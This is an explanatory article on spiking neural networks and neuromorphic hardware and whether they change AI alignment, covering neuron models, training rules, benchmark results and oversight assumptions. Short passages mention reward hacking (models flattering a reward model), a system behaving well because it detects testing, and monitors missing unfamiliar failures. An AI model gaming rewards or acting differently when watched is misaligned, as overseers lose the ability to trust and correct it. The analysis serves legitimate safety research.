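# Do Neuromorphic and Spiking Architectures Change the Alignment Problem?

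## Spiking networks, neuromorphic chips and what alignment methods assume

The units of a spiking neural network send each other brief all-or-nothing pulses, roughly as nerve cells do. Units in conventional networks, such as the transformers behind today's chatbots, pass continuous numbers instead. Neuromorphic hardware consists of chips modeled on the nervous system, often designed to run spiking networks. The main attraction of both is that they could use less energy. The human brain runs on only about 20 watts.

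AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including in situations that nobody tested. Researchers have developed nearly all alignment methods on conventional networks, which run on graphics processors (GPUs) and learn by backpropagation, an algorithm that works out how much each connection contributed to an error. Spiking and neuromorphic designs hold information differently, compute at different moments and sometimes learn differently. Whether any of these differences makes alignment harder or easier depends on which one it is, and people often fail to distinguish them.

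### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

The leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neuron is the most common spiking neuron in deep learning, according to *Accelerating SNN Training with Stochastic Parallelizable Spiking Neurons* (2023), and Intel used it in designing its Loihi chip.

The neuron keeps a running total, its membrane potential U. At every time step the old total shrinks by a constant factor β, a number between 0 and 1. This is the leak. Then the new input X adds to what remains:

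U(t) = βU(t−1) + X(t)

The neuron sends a spike only if the result reaches a threshold, and its total then drops back to zero. Each spike arriving from another neuron adds the weight of its connection to the input X. *Enabling Spike-based Backpropagation for Training Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2019) describes the same cycle in electrical terms, with weighted spikes feeding a current into a potential that decays exponentially.

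With β = 0.9 and a threshold of 1, a constant input of 0.3 raises the potential through 0.30, 0.57 and 0.81 to 1.03, so the neuron fires at the fourth step, resets and starts again. A constant input of 0.05 never produces a spike, because the potential levels off at 0.5, where the tenth lost to the leak at each step equals the input. For any constant input X, the potential levels off at X/(1−β) if the neuron doesn't fire first. Here that is ten times the input, so this neuron never fires at constant inputs of 0.1 or less.

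*Training Deep Spiking Neural Networks using Backpropagation* (2016) points out that spiking neurons typically need high thresholds to behave stably. These thresholds can leave many neurons silent, or "dead", so that they take no part in training.

The leak also makes the neuron sensitive to timing. Suppose two pulses of 0.6 arrive on consecutive steps. The potential rises to 0.6, then to 1.14, and the neuron fires. If the second pulse arrives five steps after the first, the leak has by then cut the first to 0.35, so the total peaks at 0.95 and the neuron does not fire. The total input is the same in both cases, so an ordinary feed-forward unit, which adds up its inputs once and keeps no memory of them, would give the same output for both.

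A neuron's spikes don't carry all the information it receives. Constant inputs of 0.30 and 0.35 both produce one spike every four steps, so someone who saw only the spikes could not tell the inputs apart. The potential reaches 1.03 in one case and 1.20 in the other, but resetting it to zero discards whatever lies above the threshold. Some designs subtract the threshold instead, which keeps the surplus.

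In theory, spiking networks are as powerful as conventional ones, as *Training Deep Spiking Neural Networks using Backpropagation* notes, but they were hard to train. Backpropagation needs derivatives, and a spike is a jump from 0 to 1 that has no useful derivative. Researchers therefore turned to workarounds such as surrogate gradients (smooth stand-ins for the missing derivative) and local learning rules.

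### How spikes carry numbers

A single spike is always the same size, so any quantity has to show up in how many spikes there are or when they come. The example neuron illustrates both:

| Constant input | First spike | Spikes in 28 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | never | 0 |
| 0.2 | step 7 | 4 |
| 0.3 | step 4 | 7 |
| 0.6 | step 2 | 14 |

A rate code represents a value by the number of spikes in a time window (the right-hand column). A missing spike does little harm, but the network needs many steps and many spikes to represent a number with any precision. Timing codes use when neurons fire. In the simplest one, the time to the first spike represents the value, so a strong input produces its answer at step 2 and the neuron doesn't need to fire again. Other timing codes use the order in which a group of neurons fires, or the gaps between spikes. Timing codes are fast and use few spikes, but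 a delayed spike changes the value represented.

The choice of spike code also affects learning. *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning* (Eshraghian, Ward and Neftci, 2021), a widely used tutorial, describes a "delicate interplay" between encoding data as spikes and the learning process.

Spiking language models have added a code based more on computer arithmetic than on biology. *SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) rounds each activation to an 8-bit integer and sends its binary digits one at a time, with 1 as a spike and 0 as silence, over seven steps with a sign. The number 5 is 101 in binary, so it takes two spikes, whereas a rate code would take five. The receiving circuit gives each spike its binary place value and adds the results.

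### Computing on events, with memory close by

A GPU normally multiplies whole arrays of numbers at every step, including the zeros. Event-driven computation skips the zeros. As Pan and colleagues explain, a spiking neuron updates its state only when a spike reaches it. Each update also takes little computation. Because a spike is either present or absent, the hardware can add the connection's weight to the receiving neuron's total without multiplying. How much energy this saves depends on how often the network's neurons fire, and a network whose neurons fire at almost every step would save little.

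Where the weights are stored also matters. Conventional computers, known as von Neumann machines, keep memory and processor separate and move data between them. In a large neural network, moving data can use more energy than the arithmetic. Neuromorphic systems put memory and processing together, which *A New Era in Computing*, by Chen, Xu and colleagues, treats as what distinguishes them from von Neumann machines.

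In *Neuromorphic computing at scale*, a review in *Nature*, Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of what the field hopes to gain. They list tightly coupled memory and computation, sparse coding through spikes, and local learning, which saves the energy used to send errors back through many layers. They write that these features are no "magical solution" and that engineers could achieve the same savings from the top down, without copying biology, but they expect evolution's solutions to be the quicker route. A chip may therefore save energy in the ways the brain does without resembling it in any other respect.

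### Digital, analog and memristive chips

Most of the large machines are digital and store potentials and weights as exact binary numbers. The best-known example is Intel's Loihi 2. Sandia, an American national laboratory with a large Loihi 2 system, describes the chip's computation as spiking, event-based and sparse, with memory and processing combined. SpiNNaker2, which came out of TU Dresden and the earlier SpiNNaker project at Manchester, takes a more general approach. Each chip has 153 small Arm cores, from the family of processors used in phones, and added accelerators for machine learning and neuromorphic work (Sandia, 2025). The cores simulate neurons in software, and the accelerators handle both spiking and conventional deep networks, according to NEST Conference's *The SpiNNaker2 neuromorphic system for large-scale brain simulation and energy-efficient AI* (2025).

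IBM's NorthPole is also digital and brain-inspired, chiefly in placing memory among its computing units, but it does not spike. Kudithipudi and colleagues leave it out of their count of neuromorphic systems because neurons are not its core compute units. Other writers include it, which is one reason to check claims about "neuromorphic chips" carefully.

Analog chips compute with physical quantities such as voltage and current. The membrane potential is an actual voltage on a capacitor, charge leaks away through the circuit, and a comparator triggers the spike. Memristive chips use memristors, components whose electrical resistance depends on the current that has passed through them and persists when the power goes off. An array of memristors stores a network's weights as conductances. When the chip applies input voltages to the rows, each device passes a current equal to voltage times conductance,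 and the currents add up along each column, so the array computes a whole layer's weighted sums where the weights are stored. Analog computation is less precise than digital because devices vary from one to the next, pick up noise and drift with time and temperature.

These machines have far fewer neurons. The timeline by Kudithipudi and colleagues lists 3.9 million for the analog system BrainScaleS-1 at Heidelberg and 12,300 for the memristive NeuRRAM, compared with 1.15 billion for Loihi 2 and 5.2 billion for SpiNNaker2.

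### Three meanings of "neuromorphic"

"Neuromorphic" can refer to a chip, a spiking network, or a design that copies how the brain is organised, and each can occur without the others. Researchers often train spiking networks on GPUs. Intel promotes its largest Loihi 2 machine partly for speeding up "mainstream conventional deep learning models". A programmer could also build an agent around simulated dopamine and pain signals in ordinary software, without a spiking network.

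| Meaning | Defining feature | An example on its own | Alignment questions that turn on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip | Memory beside computation, often event-driven | NorthPole running a conventional image classifier | Whether people can freeze, copy and audit a system, above all one that keeps learning on the chip |
| The spiking network | Units with membrane potentials that emit spikes | A LIF network running on a GPU | How well training steers it, whether people can read its activity, how it fails and whether monitors notice |
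| The brain's organisation | Learning or motivation systems that follow the brain's | A software agent with a simulated reward system | What pain-like or empathy-like circuits do to behaviour, and whether brain-like AGI would be safer |

(Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical general AI that copies the brain's main learning and motivation algorithms, on any hardware.)

These distinctions are easy to overlook. The argument that neuromorphic AI will be kinder because human brains produce empathy is about motivation systems, so the existence of a machine with a billion spiking neurons spread over many chips doesn't support it. The worry that neuromorphic AI will keep changing after its release is fair for a chip that updates its own weights in use, but it doesn't apply to a spiking model with frozen weights on a GPU. Local learning rules fit more than one category in the table, since their inventors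 took them from neuroscience, researchers use them to train spiking networks and some manufacturers build them into chips. Even with these rules, it helps to ask which property of the system an argument relies on.

### The state of the technology in late 2026

Some neuromorphic machines can now simulate more than a billion neurons. TU Dresden's *Milestone for energy-efficient AI systems* (2025) reports that the university's SpiNNcloud went into operation in April 2025 with 35,000 SpiNNaker2 chips and over five million cores. It can simulate up to five billion neurons in real time. In June 2026, TU Dresden's *Dresden Science Night 2026* (2026) still described it as the world's largest supercomputer of its kind. Zhejiang University's Darwin Monkey has 960 Darwin 3 chips, more than two billion spiking neurons and over 100 billion connections, and draws about 2,000 watts, according to EHangzhou's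 *Chinese researchers build computer that thinks like a monkey* (2025). Intel's Hala Point, the machine at Sandia, has 1.15 billion neurons on 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in a case the size of a microwave oven.

These figures deserve some caution because a SpiNNaker2 machine has no fixed number of neurons, only cores that simulate them. eeNews Europe's *World's largest neuromorphic supercomputer aims at 10bn neurons* breaks the Dresden total down into eight racks, with 90 cards per rack, 48 chips per card, 152 cores per chip and about 1,000 neurons per core. Silicon Saxony's *SpiNNcloud Expands in Germany with Leipzig University AI and HPC System* (2025) gave a figure of 10.5 billion neurons when the company behind the system announced a machine with about 650,000 cores for Leipzig University. At 1,000 neurons per core, the Leipzig machine would simulate about 0.65 billion, so the larger figure probably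 refers to the biggest system the company could build.

The same company has since renamed itself Sparxity. Peddie (2026), in *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich*, reports that the company has installed 656,640 cores at Germany's Jülich Supercomputing Centre, equal to exactly one rack of the Dresden layout. It now sells the machine as "sparse computing" and is expanding from neuromorphic work into running AI models in general.

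A neuron count is a poor guide to a network's ability, which depends on what the network has learned. Language models are better evidence of that, and *SpikingBrain* (2025), from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, shows how far spiking versions have come. It presents one model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and another with 76 billion, only some of which are active for any given word. Both were trained on GPUs from the Chinese maker MetaX, and the spike coding left about 69 percent of the possible spike positions empty.

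The successor, SpikingBrain2.0, has 5 billion parameters. Pan and colleagues did not train it from scratch. They started from Qwen3-4B, a small conventional model from the Chinese company Alibaba, kept most of its weights, replaced most of its attention layers (the parts that relate each word to earlier ones) with cheaper kinds and retrained the result on 14 billion tokens, or word fragments. They then tuned it to follow instructions. Their scores for the tuned models, in percent:

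| Test | SpikingBrain-7B | SpikingBrain2.0-5B | Qwen3-4B (conventional) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 66.3 | 69.1 | 72.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 66.9 | 81.0 | 89.2 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | not reported | 52.3 | 72.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 40.2 | 71.3 | 86.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 43.1 | 68.8 | 81.0 |

The newer model is clearly better than the older one but still clearly behind the conventional model it came from. The gap was narrower before instruction tuning, when the newer model averaged 66.3 over eight tests and the conventional model averaged 69.6, and it is wider on harder mathematics. A version of the newer model tuned for step-by-step reasoning solved 33 percent of the problems from the 2024 AIME, an American competition for school students, and 47 percent after further training on a stronger model's outputs. Qwen's reasoning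 version solved 77 percent.

These gaps reflect more than the effect of spikes. The conversion also changed the attention layers, and Pan and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall that remained after tuning to limited training data. They measured the effect of the spike coding separately and found a loss of 0.69 percent compared with the full-precision model.

That loss is small partly because the model spikes only in a limited sense. Conventional spiking neurons reset and depend on earlier steps, which makes them poorly suited to large-scale GPU training, so builders of large models remove those dynamics and keep only activations that can be expanded into spikes. SpikingBrain2.0 lacks the leak in the LIF equation. It is closer to a compressed transformer with an unusual number format than to the neuron in the worked example, and an argument that depends on membrane potentials evolving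 over time may not apply to it.

The model doesn't need a neuromorphic chip either. Pan and colleagues report that such a chip would use 46 to 48 percent less power than an ordinary 8-bit design, but those figures come from simulation. They write that neuromorphic hardware is not yet widely available and that most language-model work still relies on GPUs. Darwin Monkey does run what EHangzhou describes as a brain-like version of the Chinese model DeepSeek, but the claim comes without published scores.

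Kudithipudi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neuromorphic computing had not yet had its "AlexNet moment", a reference to the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012 with just two GPUs. That is still true in late 2026. The leading AI models are conventional networks, and SpikingBrain2.0 trails Qwen3-4B, which is far smaller than they are. For the most capable systems, the effect of spikes on alignment is therefore still hypothetical. It is a more immediate question for small devices such as sensors and robots, where low power matters most.

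### What current alignment methods take for granted

Developers cannwrite down everything they want from an AI system, so they train it on examples and rewards. A network can do well on all of them and still have learned something its developers did not intend, with the difference appearing only in situations the training did not cover. A capable system might also behave well because it has detected that it is being tested. Developers therefore also rely on oversight, in which people correct, test, inspect and monitor the system.

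Both rest on assumptions that people rarely spell out, because conventional networks on digital chips mostly satisfy them. They don't satisfy them fully, since reward signals have loopholes, researchers understand only part of what happens inside a transformer, and monitors miss things. To be fair, a spiking or neuromorphic system should be compared with real transformers, which have these flaws.

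1. Developers can aim a training signal at behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, developers train a second network to predict which answer people will prefer, and the main network then learns to produce answers that score well. Backpropagation turns the score into a specific correction for every weight, including weights dozens of layers away from the output. Without such a route, developers could still reward or punish a system, but they would have much less control over what the reward changed.

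2. The weights stay fixed after testing. Evaluators put a particular version of a model through thousands of trials, and the developer then releases that version. The results apply to the released system because it is the same set of numbers. A chatbot does adapt within a conversation, since earlier text affects later answers, but its weights stay put. When the developer changes them, the result is a new version that can go back for testing.

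3. People can copy the weights. A company runs many identical instances of a model at once, so a fault in one is a fault in all, and a repair reaches all of them. Copies also make experiments possible. Researchers can alter one copy and compare it with an untouched one, replay a failure from the exact state in which it occurred, or return to last month's version if the new one turns out badly.

4. People can record a network's activity and understand it. Recording is easy on a GPU, where software can save any activation in any layer. Understanding takes more work. Researchers train probes, small classifiers that try to predict a property from the activations (whether the model represents a statement as true, for instance). They also break activations down into simpler components that may correspond to concepts, and test their reading by changing a component and watching what happens to the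 output.

5. Monitors recognise failures when they occur. A monitor is a second model or a simpler classifier that checks inputs, outputs, written reasoning or internal activity and flags what looks dangerous. Its designers build it from failures they already know about, such as prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, or images with small alterations that cause a wrong label. A system that went wrong in some unfamiliar way could get past a monitor with an excellent record on conventional networks.

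## How spiking networks are trained: global gradients and local learning rules

Spiking networks are hard to train because suitable weights are hard to find, not because of any limit on what the networks can represent. *Spiking Neural Networks* (Biccari, 2025) proves that, with suitable weights, LIF networks with a conventional readout stage can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired.

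Researchers mostly train spiking networks by converting a trained conventional network, running backpropagation with an approximate derivative, or using local rules, which change each connection using signals available at that connection. Evolutionary search needs no derivatives, but *NeuroTrain*, a survey of the field's training methods by Caviglia, Marostica and colleagues (2026), reports that no purely gradient-free method has matched gradient training on large image benchmarks.

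### Why a spike has no useful derivative

Backpropagation depends on knowing how much the output changes when a weight changes very slightly. The example neuron from the previous section fires at every fourth step when its constant input is 0.3. If a slightly larger weight raises the input to 0.31, the neuron still fires at every fourth step, as it does for any input between about 0.291 and 0.369. Just above that range, it fires at every third step.

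The firing rate changes in jumps as the weight changes. Between jumps the derivative is zero, so it doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. At the jumps the derivative is undefined. Backpropagation multiplies derivatives along the path from the output back to a weight, so a single zero makes the product zero, and a deep spiking network has a step function like this at every layer.

### Converting a trained network

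Conversion avoids the problem by doing all the learning in a conventional network. Many such networks use a unit called a ReLU, which passes on positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A spiking neuron's firing rate behaves much like a ReLU's output if the neuron has no leak and subtracts the threshold when it fires. With a threshold of 1 and a constant input of 0.374, it fires 3 times in 10 steps, 37 times in 100 and 374 times in 1,000. The error in its firing rate shrinks roughly as 1/T, where T is the number of steps.

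To convert a trained conventional network into a spiking one, engineers copy its weights, replace each ReLU with a spiking neuron, and rescale the weights and thresholds to keep firing rates in a usable range. Caviglia and colleagues list the errors that remain. A neuron can fire at most once per step, so over T steps it can represent only T + 1 levels, and it cuts off large values. Spikes that arrive unevenly also distort what the next layer receives. Early conversions of deep image classifiers needed up to about 2,500 steps, which reduced the energy savings. A later method trains the conventional network with a stepped activation that matches the possible spike counts, and reaches competitive accuracy in four steps.

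Developers who use conversion can do preference training beforehand with the usual tools. They would still have to test the converted network, because rounding errors that barely affect average accuracy could change particular answers. Conversion also doesn't provide a way for the network to keep learning on the chip.

The models in *SpikingBrain*, like their successor, combine conversion with additional training. They match many open transformers with less than 2 percent of the usual training data, but that figure covers only the additional training, and the starting weights had already been trained on far more data.

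### Backpropagation through time with a surrogate gradient

Direct training keeps the spikes and replaces only the derivative. While the network runs, its neurons fire all-or-nothing as usual. When the algorithm works backward from the error, it treats each spike as if it came from a smooth curve. Hunter, Shuvo and Roy (2026), in *Spiking Neural Networks for Continuous Control*, use the common S-shaped sigmoid curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), whose slope then stands in for the missing derivative:

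∂S/∂U ≈ α · σ(α(U − θ)) · [1 − σ(α(U − θ))]

S is the spike (1 or 0), U the membrane potential, θ the threshold and α the steepness of the curve. With α = 4 and θ = 1, the surrogate slope is 1 at the threshold, 0.42 at a potential of 0.5 and 0.07 at a potential of zero. The example neuron with a constant input of 0.05 never fires because its potential levels off at 0.5. The true derivative is zero there, so training with it would never change the neuron's inputs. With the surrogate slope of 0.42, training can strengthen those inputs until the neuron fires.

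The membrane potential carries over from step to step. If it keeps 90 percent of its value at each step and the neuron doesn't reset, an input from ten steps ago has 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, of the effect of the same input now. The training algorithm therefore also has to work backward in time, which backpropagation through time does by treating every time step as another layer. It has to store the network's state at every step and wait until the run is over before it updates any weight. *Spike-based neuromorphic computing* (Gebregiorgis, Yousefzadeh and colleagues) reports that this usually takes too much memory for learning on a chip.

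The surrogate is an approximation, but it works well. Its exact shape matters little, although its scale can affect stability. The best-performing spiking networks rely on it. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, cite QKFormer, a spiking transformer that classifies 85.65 percent of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand categories. (Attackers benefit too, since they use the same gradients to search for inputs that fool a network.)

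Surrogate gradients also let developers train on rewards. Hunter and colleagues trained agents to control a simulated two-legged walker, ten with a spiking network choosing the actions and ten with a conventional one. In both cases, conventional networks evaluated the actions during training. At the largest network size, the spiking agents averaged 274 points and the conventional agents 225. At the next size down, the spiking agents averaged 197 and the conventional agents 260. None of the differences was statistically significant, but scores varied so much between runs that a fairly large difference could go undetected in ten runs. The spiking agents took about three times as long to train on ordinary hardware.

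### Spike-timing-dependent plasticity

Local rules do without the backward pass. The best known is spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), which neuroscientists first observed in living neurons. A connection strengthens if its sending neuron fires shortly before its receiving neuron, and weakens if the order is reversed. In the basic version, which considers one pair of spikes at a time, with Δt the time of the receiving neuron's spike minus the time of the sending neuron's:

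Δw = A₊ · e^(−Δt/τ₊) if Δt > 0

Δw = −A₋ · e^(Δt/τ₋) if Δt < 0

A₊ and A₋ set the largest possible changes, while τ₊ and τ₋ set how quickly the effect fades as the time between spikes increases. With A₊ = 0.01 and τ₊ = 20 milliseconds, a gap of 5 milliseconds adds 0.0078 to the weight and a gap of 40 milliseconds adds 0.0014.

The STDP formula has no term for a task or for anyone's preferences. STDP learns patterns that recur. A security camera that learned this way would become good at recognising whatever passes it most often, such as buses, whether or not its owner cares about them.

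Gebregiorgis and colleagues point out that rules of this kind usually can't be derived from a sensible loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Applied directly, they often cause runaway activity, because a stronger connection makes the receiving neuron fire more, which strengthens the connection again. Designers counter this with competition between neurons and adaptive thresholds. With such additions, a two-layer network that learned without supervision reached 95 percent accuracy on MNIST, a test of handwritten digit recognition. Theorists have found an objective for one special case. Caviglia and colleagues report that in circuits where neurons compete and only the winner fires, STDP approximates a standard statistical method for finding clusters in data. Even there, STDP optimises a description of the input, without using any information about what people want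 from the output.

### Rewards and eligibility traces

Three-factor rules give trainers a way in. They combine the activity of the two neurons with a signal broadcast across the network:

Δw = η · M(t) · e(t)

The learning rate η is a small constant, and M is the broadcast signal, often a reward. Each connection keeps an eligibility trace e of how recently its two neurons were active together, which fades over time. The trace is needed because rewards usually arrive after the activity that led to them.

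Suppose a connection helps trigger a useful action. This sets its trace to 1, and the trace then decays with a time constant of one second. When a reward arrives half a second later, the trace has fallen to e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. With η = 0.01 and M = 1, the weight rises by 0.01 × 1 × 0.61, or about 0.006.

A second connection was active at the same moment but did not influence the action. Its trace is also 0.61 and it receives the same M, so its weight also rises by 0.006. Backpropagation would not have changed this weight, because a connection with no influence on the output has a derivative of zero.

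Repeated trials can separate the two connections if M is the reward minus the expected reward, much as dopamine seems to signal in the brain. Suppose a reward of 1 comes in 80 percent of trials and no reward comes in the rest, so the expected reward is 0.8. M is then 0.2 after a reward and −0.8 after none. For the coincidental connection, M averages 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, so the changes cancel out. If reward follows in 95 percent of the trials in which the useful connection is active, its average M is 0.95 × 0.2 − 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.15, so it keeps growing. Learning is slow because that average is small compared with the variation between trials, and it gets slower as more connections change at once and add to the noise.

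### What developers use gradients for

*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual form of preference training, as policy-gradient optimisation against a learned reward model, typically with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. Without that penalty, the simplest policy-gradient update looks a lot like a three-factor rule:

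Δw = η · (R − b) · ∂log p/∂w

R is the score for the whole answer, b is the expected score, and p is the probability the model gave to that answer. R − b is a single number, like M. The important difference is in the last factor, because the derivative measures how each weight influenced the answer, whereas an eligibility trace measures only whether a connection was recently active. A trainer using a local rule can therefore give the network the same score for its behaviour, but that score adjusts the individual weights much less precisely.

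| What developers do | What the global gradient adds | What they could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Train on human preferences | Each weight's influence on the answer | Broadcast the score as M |
| Penalise a behaviour they can measure in the output | The same | Broadcast a negative M when the behaviour occurs |
| Penalise a pattern of internal activity | A route back to the layers that produced the pattern | Give individual layers their own targets |
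| Trace an output to its causes | An estimate for every unit from one backward pass | Silence units one at a time and rerun the network |

None of these tasks strictly requires a global gradient, but the alternatives take more computation or are less exact. Silencing a million neurons one at a time takes a million extra runs. If each layer has a separate target, an early layer can meet its own target and still produce output that later layers can't use well, a weakness that Caviglia and colleagues call "weak coupling".

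Tracing an output to its causes also doesn't depend on how the network learned. If developers can copy the weights into a simulator, they can calculate surrogate gradients there, even for a network trained entirely with local rules. The quality of the surrogate limits how accurate the result is.

### How far a broadcast signal can steer a network

Trainers have very little control over a network that learns only by STDP, a local rule. They can choose the inputs and the settings but can't express approval or disapproval. A three-factor rule, which is also local, lets them do so, and their influence then depends on how much of the network responds.

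In spiking networks trained with local rules, people's labels often affect only the last layer. *Multi-Depth Temporal Fusion for Feedforward, Locally Trained Spiking Neural Networks* (Attar, Cicciarella and Rossi, 2026) describes an image classifier with four layers that learn by plain STDP and a final layer that learns from reward and punishment, which is the only place the labels are used. If an earlier layer suppresses some feature of the image, later rewards can't restore it, because no error signal reaches that layer. A robot trained this way couldn't learn to be more careful around children if its early layers had stopped distinguishing them from adults, however consistently its trainers rewarded caution.

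Attar and colleagues dealt with this by sending early spike timings directly to the final layer, bypassing the deeper layers in between. Their design scored 18.2 percentage points higher than traditional STDP and reward-modulated baselines on pictures of clothing, and 29.2 points higher on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Gains this large suggest that the deeper layers had been losing useful information, although the design also changed how the network encodes images and makes its final decision.

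M can also be several numbers instead of one. *Scalable Learning in Structured Recurrent Spiking Neural Networks without Backpropagation* (Tang, 2026) combines teaching signals at the output with fixed random feedback connections and several groups of modulatory neurons, which control when connections elsewhere in the network may change. With more separate signals, trainers can assign credit more precisely, and the method comes closer to sending each neuron its own error.

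Controlling M helps only if M is right, and conventional preference training has the same problem. *Natural Language Processing* (2026) describes how models learn to satisfy the reward model with answers that are formally correct but empty or flattering. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that needs no separate reward model, can exploit the length of answers, and that flipped preference labels distort what the model learns.

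If the reward is faulty, backpropagation concentrates the changes on weights that influenced the rewarded behaviour, so the network learns to exploit the reward efficiently. A local rule with a broadcast reward signal also strengthens connections that were merely active at the time. The network would probably take longer to learn the exploit, but there could be more side effects, and developers would have a harder time finding and reversing them.

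Random errors in M tend to cancel out over many trials, while systematic ones build up. If the expected reward is set 0.1 too low, M is 0.1 too high on every trial, and a connection with a trace of 0.61 gains an extra 0.0006 each time. After a thousand trials it has gained 0.6, which is a lot for a neuron with a threshold of 1, and the same happens to every regularly active connection, whatever its function. In the policy-gradient formula, setting b too low adds noise but no drift, because ∂log p/∂w averages to zero over all the answers the model might give. Reward-modulated STDP therefore depends on a well-learned baseline, as Caviglia and colleagues also report. How much this matters in practice is an open question. Someone could test it by training the same network on the same faulty reward under both kinds of rule.

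Trainers can also switch methods, as researchers have done by pre-training deep spiking networks with STDP and then fine-tuning them with supervision. Al Mubasher and Awad stress that two networks that compute in exactly the same way may differ only in how they learned. A local rule prevents supervised fine-tuning only while it is the only way to change the weights, as it might be on a chip that keeps learning after release and can't export what it has learned.

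### Where local rules and backpropagation overlap

E-prop, short for eligibility propagation, shows how blurred the boundary is. It approximates the gradient that backpropagation through time would calculate, but it does so while the network is still running:

∂E/∂w_ij ≈ Σ_t L_j(t) · e_ij(t)

E is the error and w_ij is the weight of the connection from neuron i to neuron j. The trace e_ij combines a running average of the sending neuron's spikes with the surrogate derivative of the receiving neuron, so this "local" rule includes a surrogate gradient. The learning signal L_j is a weighted sum of the errors at the network's outputs and, unlike a single broadcast M, differs from neuron to neuron. E-prop is therefore local in time but not in space. Its main omission is how a spike indirectly affects other neurons' later spikes.

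Unlike backpropagation through time, e-prop doesn't need memory to store past states, but it needs a trace for every connection, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of neurons in a layer. *Traces Propagation* (Pes, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule that keeps traces for neurons instead of connections and is local in both time and space.

Traces Propagation sends the input and the correct label through the network side by side. For an image of a cat, each layer adjusts its weights so that its activity moves closer to its activity for the label "cat" and away from its activity for other labels. People's labels reach every layer without a backward pass. The rule must compare at least two examples at a time, so it can't learn from each one as it arrives.

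Backpropagation can also run on neuromorphic hardware. In *The Backpropagation Algorithm Implemented on Spiking Neuromorphic Hardware*, Renner and colleagues (2024) ran it entirely on Intel's Loihi chip, training a small three-layer network to classify digits and clothing. Other researchers put an analog chip in a training loop with surrogate gradients. Gebregiorgis and colleagues explain that the network learns to compensate for differences between the chip's components because the chip's real output determines the corrections. They still regard the lack of good algorithms for learning on the chip as an essential gap in the field.

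### How much accuracy local rules lose

On small tasks, the best local rules are now almost as accurate as backpropagation through time. Pes and colleagues compare the methods on four datasets of spikes or camera events. The figures are test accuracies in percent, and the middle column covers rules such as e-prop, which are local in time but still send errors from the output or through the layers.

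| Task | Backpropagation through time | Best rule local in time only | Best fully local rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (N-MNIST) | 98.5 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| Spoken digits (SHD), no recurrent connections | 75.9 | 63.0 | 67.1 |
| Spoken digits (SHD), recurrent connections | 83.2 | 80.8 | 81.8 |
| Hand gestures (DVS-Gesture) | 98.6 | 98.5 | 98.6 |
| Photographs (DVS-CIFAR10) | 76.4 | 76.3 | 75.0 |

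The gap between the first and last columns is under two points in every row except one, where it is almost nine. Some of the numbers are slightly inflated because Pes and colleagues, for their own runs, took the best test accuracy at any point in training and averaged the top five of ten runs. The fully local rules in the table use labels throughout the network. Plain STDP does much worse. Caviglia and colleagues write that it works well only up to about five layers and remains far behind surrogate-gradient training on CIFAR-10.

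Fully local rules can fine-tune a network as well. Pes and colleagues trained a speech recogniser on many speakers and then used Traces Propagation to adapt it to a new one. It initially got 81.6 percent of the new speaker's words right. One recording per word raised this by 10 points, and all the available recordings raised it by 15.7, but accuracy on the original test fell from 79.7 percent to about 75. A developer who corrected one behaviour this way would therefore have to check the others again. The experiment doesn't show that local rules cause more forgetting than gradient-based fine-tuning, which can cause it too.

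The bigger difference is scale. The photograph and gesture networks in the table have nine layers, and the others have one hidden layer each. Al Mubasher and Awad find that local rules haven't scaled the way gradients have, and they attribute this partly to hardware, since GPUs are better suited to large, regular batches of arithmetic than to scattered local updates. Neuromorphic chips could reduce that handicap. For now, though, a developer who wants a capable spiking network has a strong reason to use gradients, which provide most of the control that developers have over conventional networks.

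### Preference training on a spiking language model

At least one group has applied preference training to a spiking language model. In *SpikingMamba*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) started from Mamba2, a conventional language model that carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. They replaced the inputs to its largest layers with spikes and trained the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to imitate the original. They then applied two preference methods: DPO, which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones, and KTO, which needs only a label of good or bad for each answer. Both used UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which another AI model rated the answers, so the preferences came only indirectly from people.

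The training used a surrogate gradient of the simplest kind, with a slope of 1 within the neuron's range and zero outside it. Preference training took about an hour on eight accelerators, compared with 42 hours for the imitation stage. The scores are average accuracies, in percent, on six tests of commonsense and reading:

| Model | Before preference training | After DPO | After KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
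| SpikingMamba | 54.6 | 56.9 | 57.2 |
| Mamba2 (conventional) | 59.4 | 60.0 | 59.8 |

The spiking model gained more than two points and the conventional one about half a point. Huang and colleagues suggest that spiking language models might benefit more from this kind of training. It's also possible that the spiking model had more to regain, since it had lost almost five points when its activations were replaced with spikes.

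In either case, preference gradients pass through a layer of spikes and change the model's behaviour. The test is easier than it sounds, because SpikingMamba's neurons are about as simple as those in SpikingBrain2.0. During training, each neuron rounds its input to a whole number between −4 and 4, and at run time it encodes that number as a short burst of spikes. It has no leak and carries no state from one word to the next, although the surrounding Mamba2 layers do carry state. Preference training of a language model whose membrane potentials evolve over a whole conversation would be harder.

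Huang and colleagues also measured only general ability. They didn't check whether the model refused harmful requests, flattered its users less or kept to its training under pressure. Developers of conventional models use preference training mainly to produce these behaviors.

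## Overseeing a chip that keeps learning: freezing, copying and auditing

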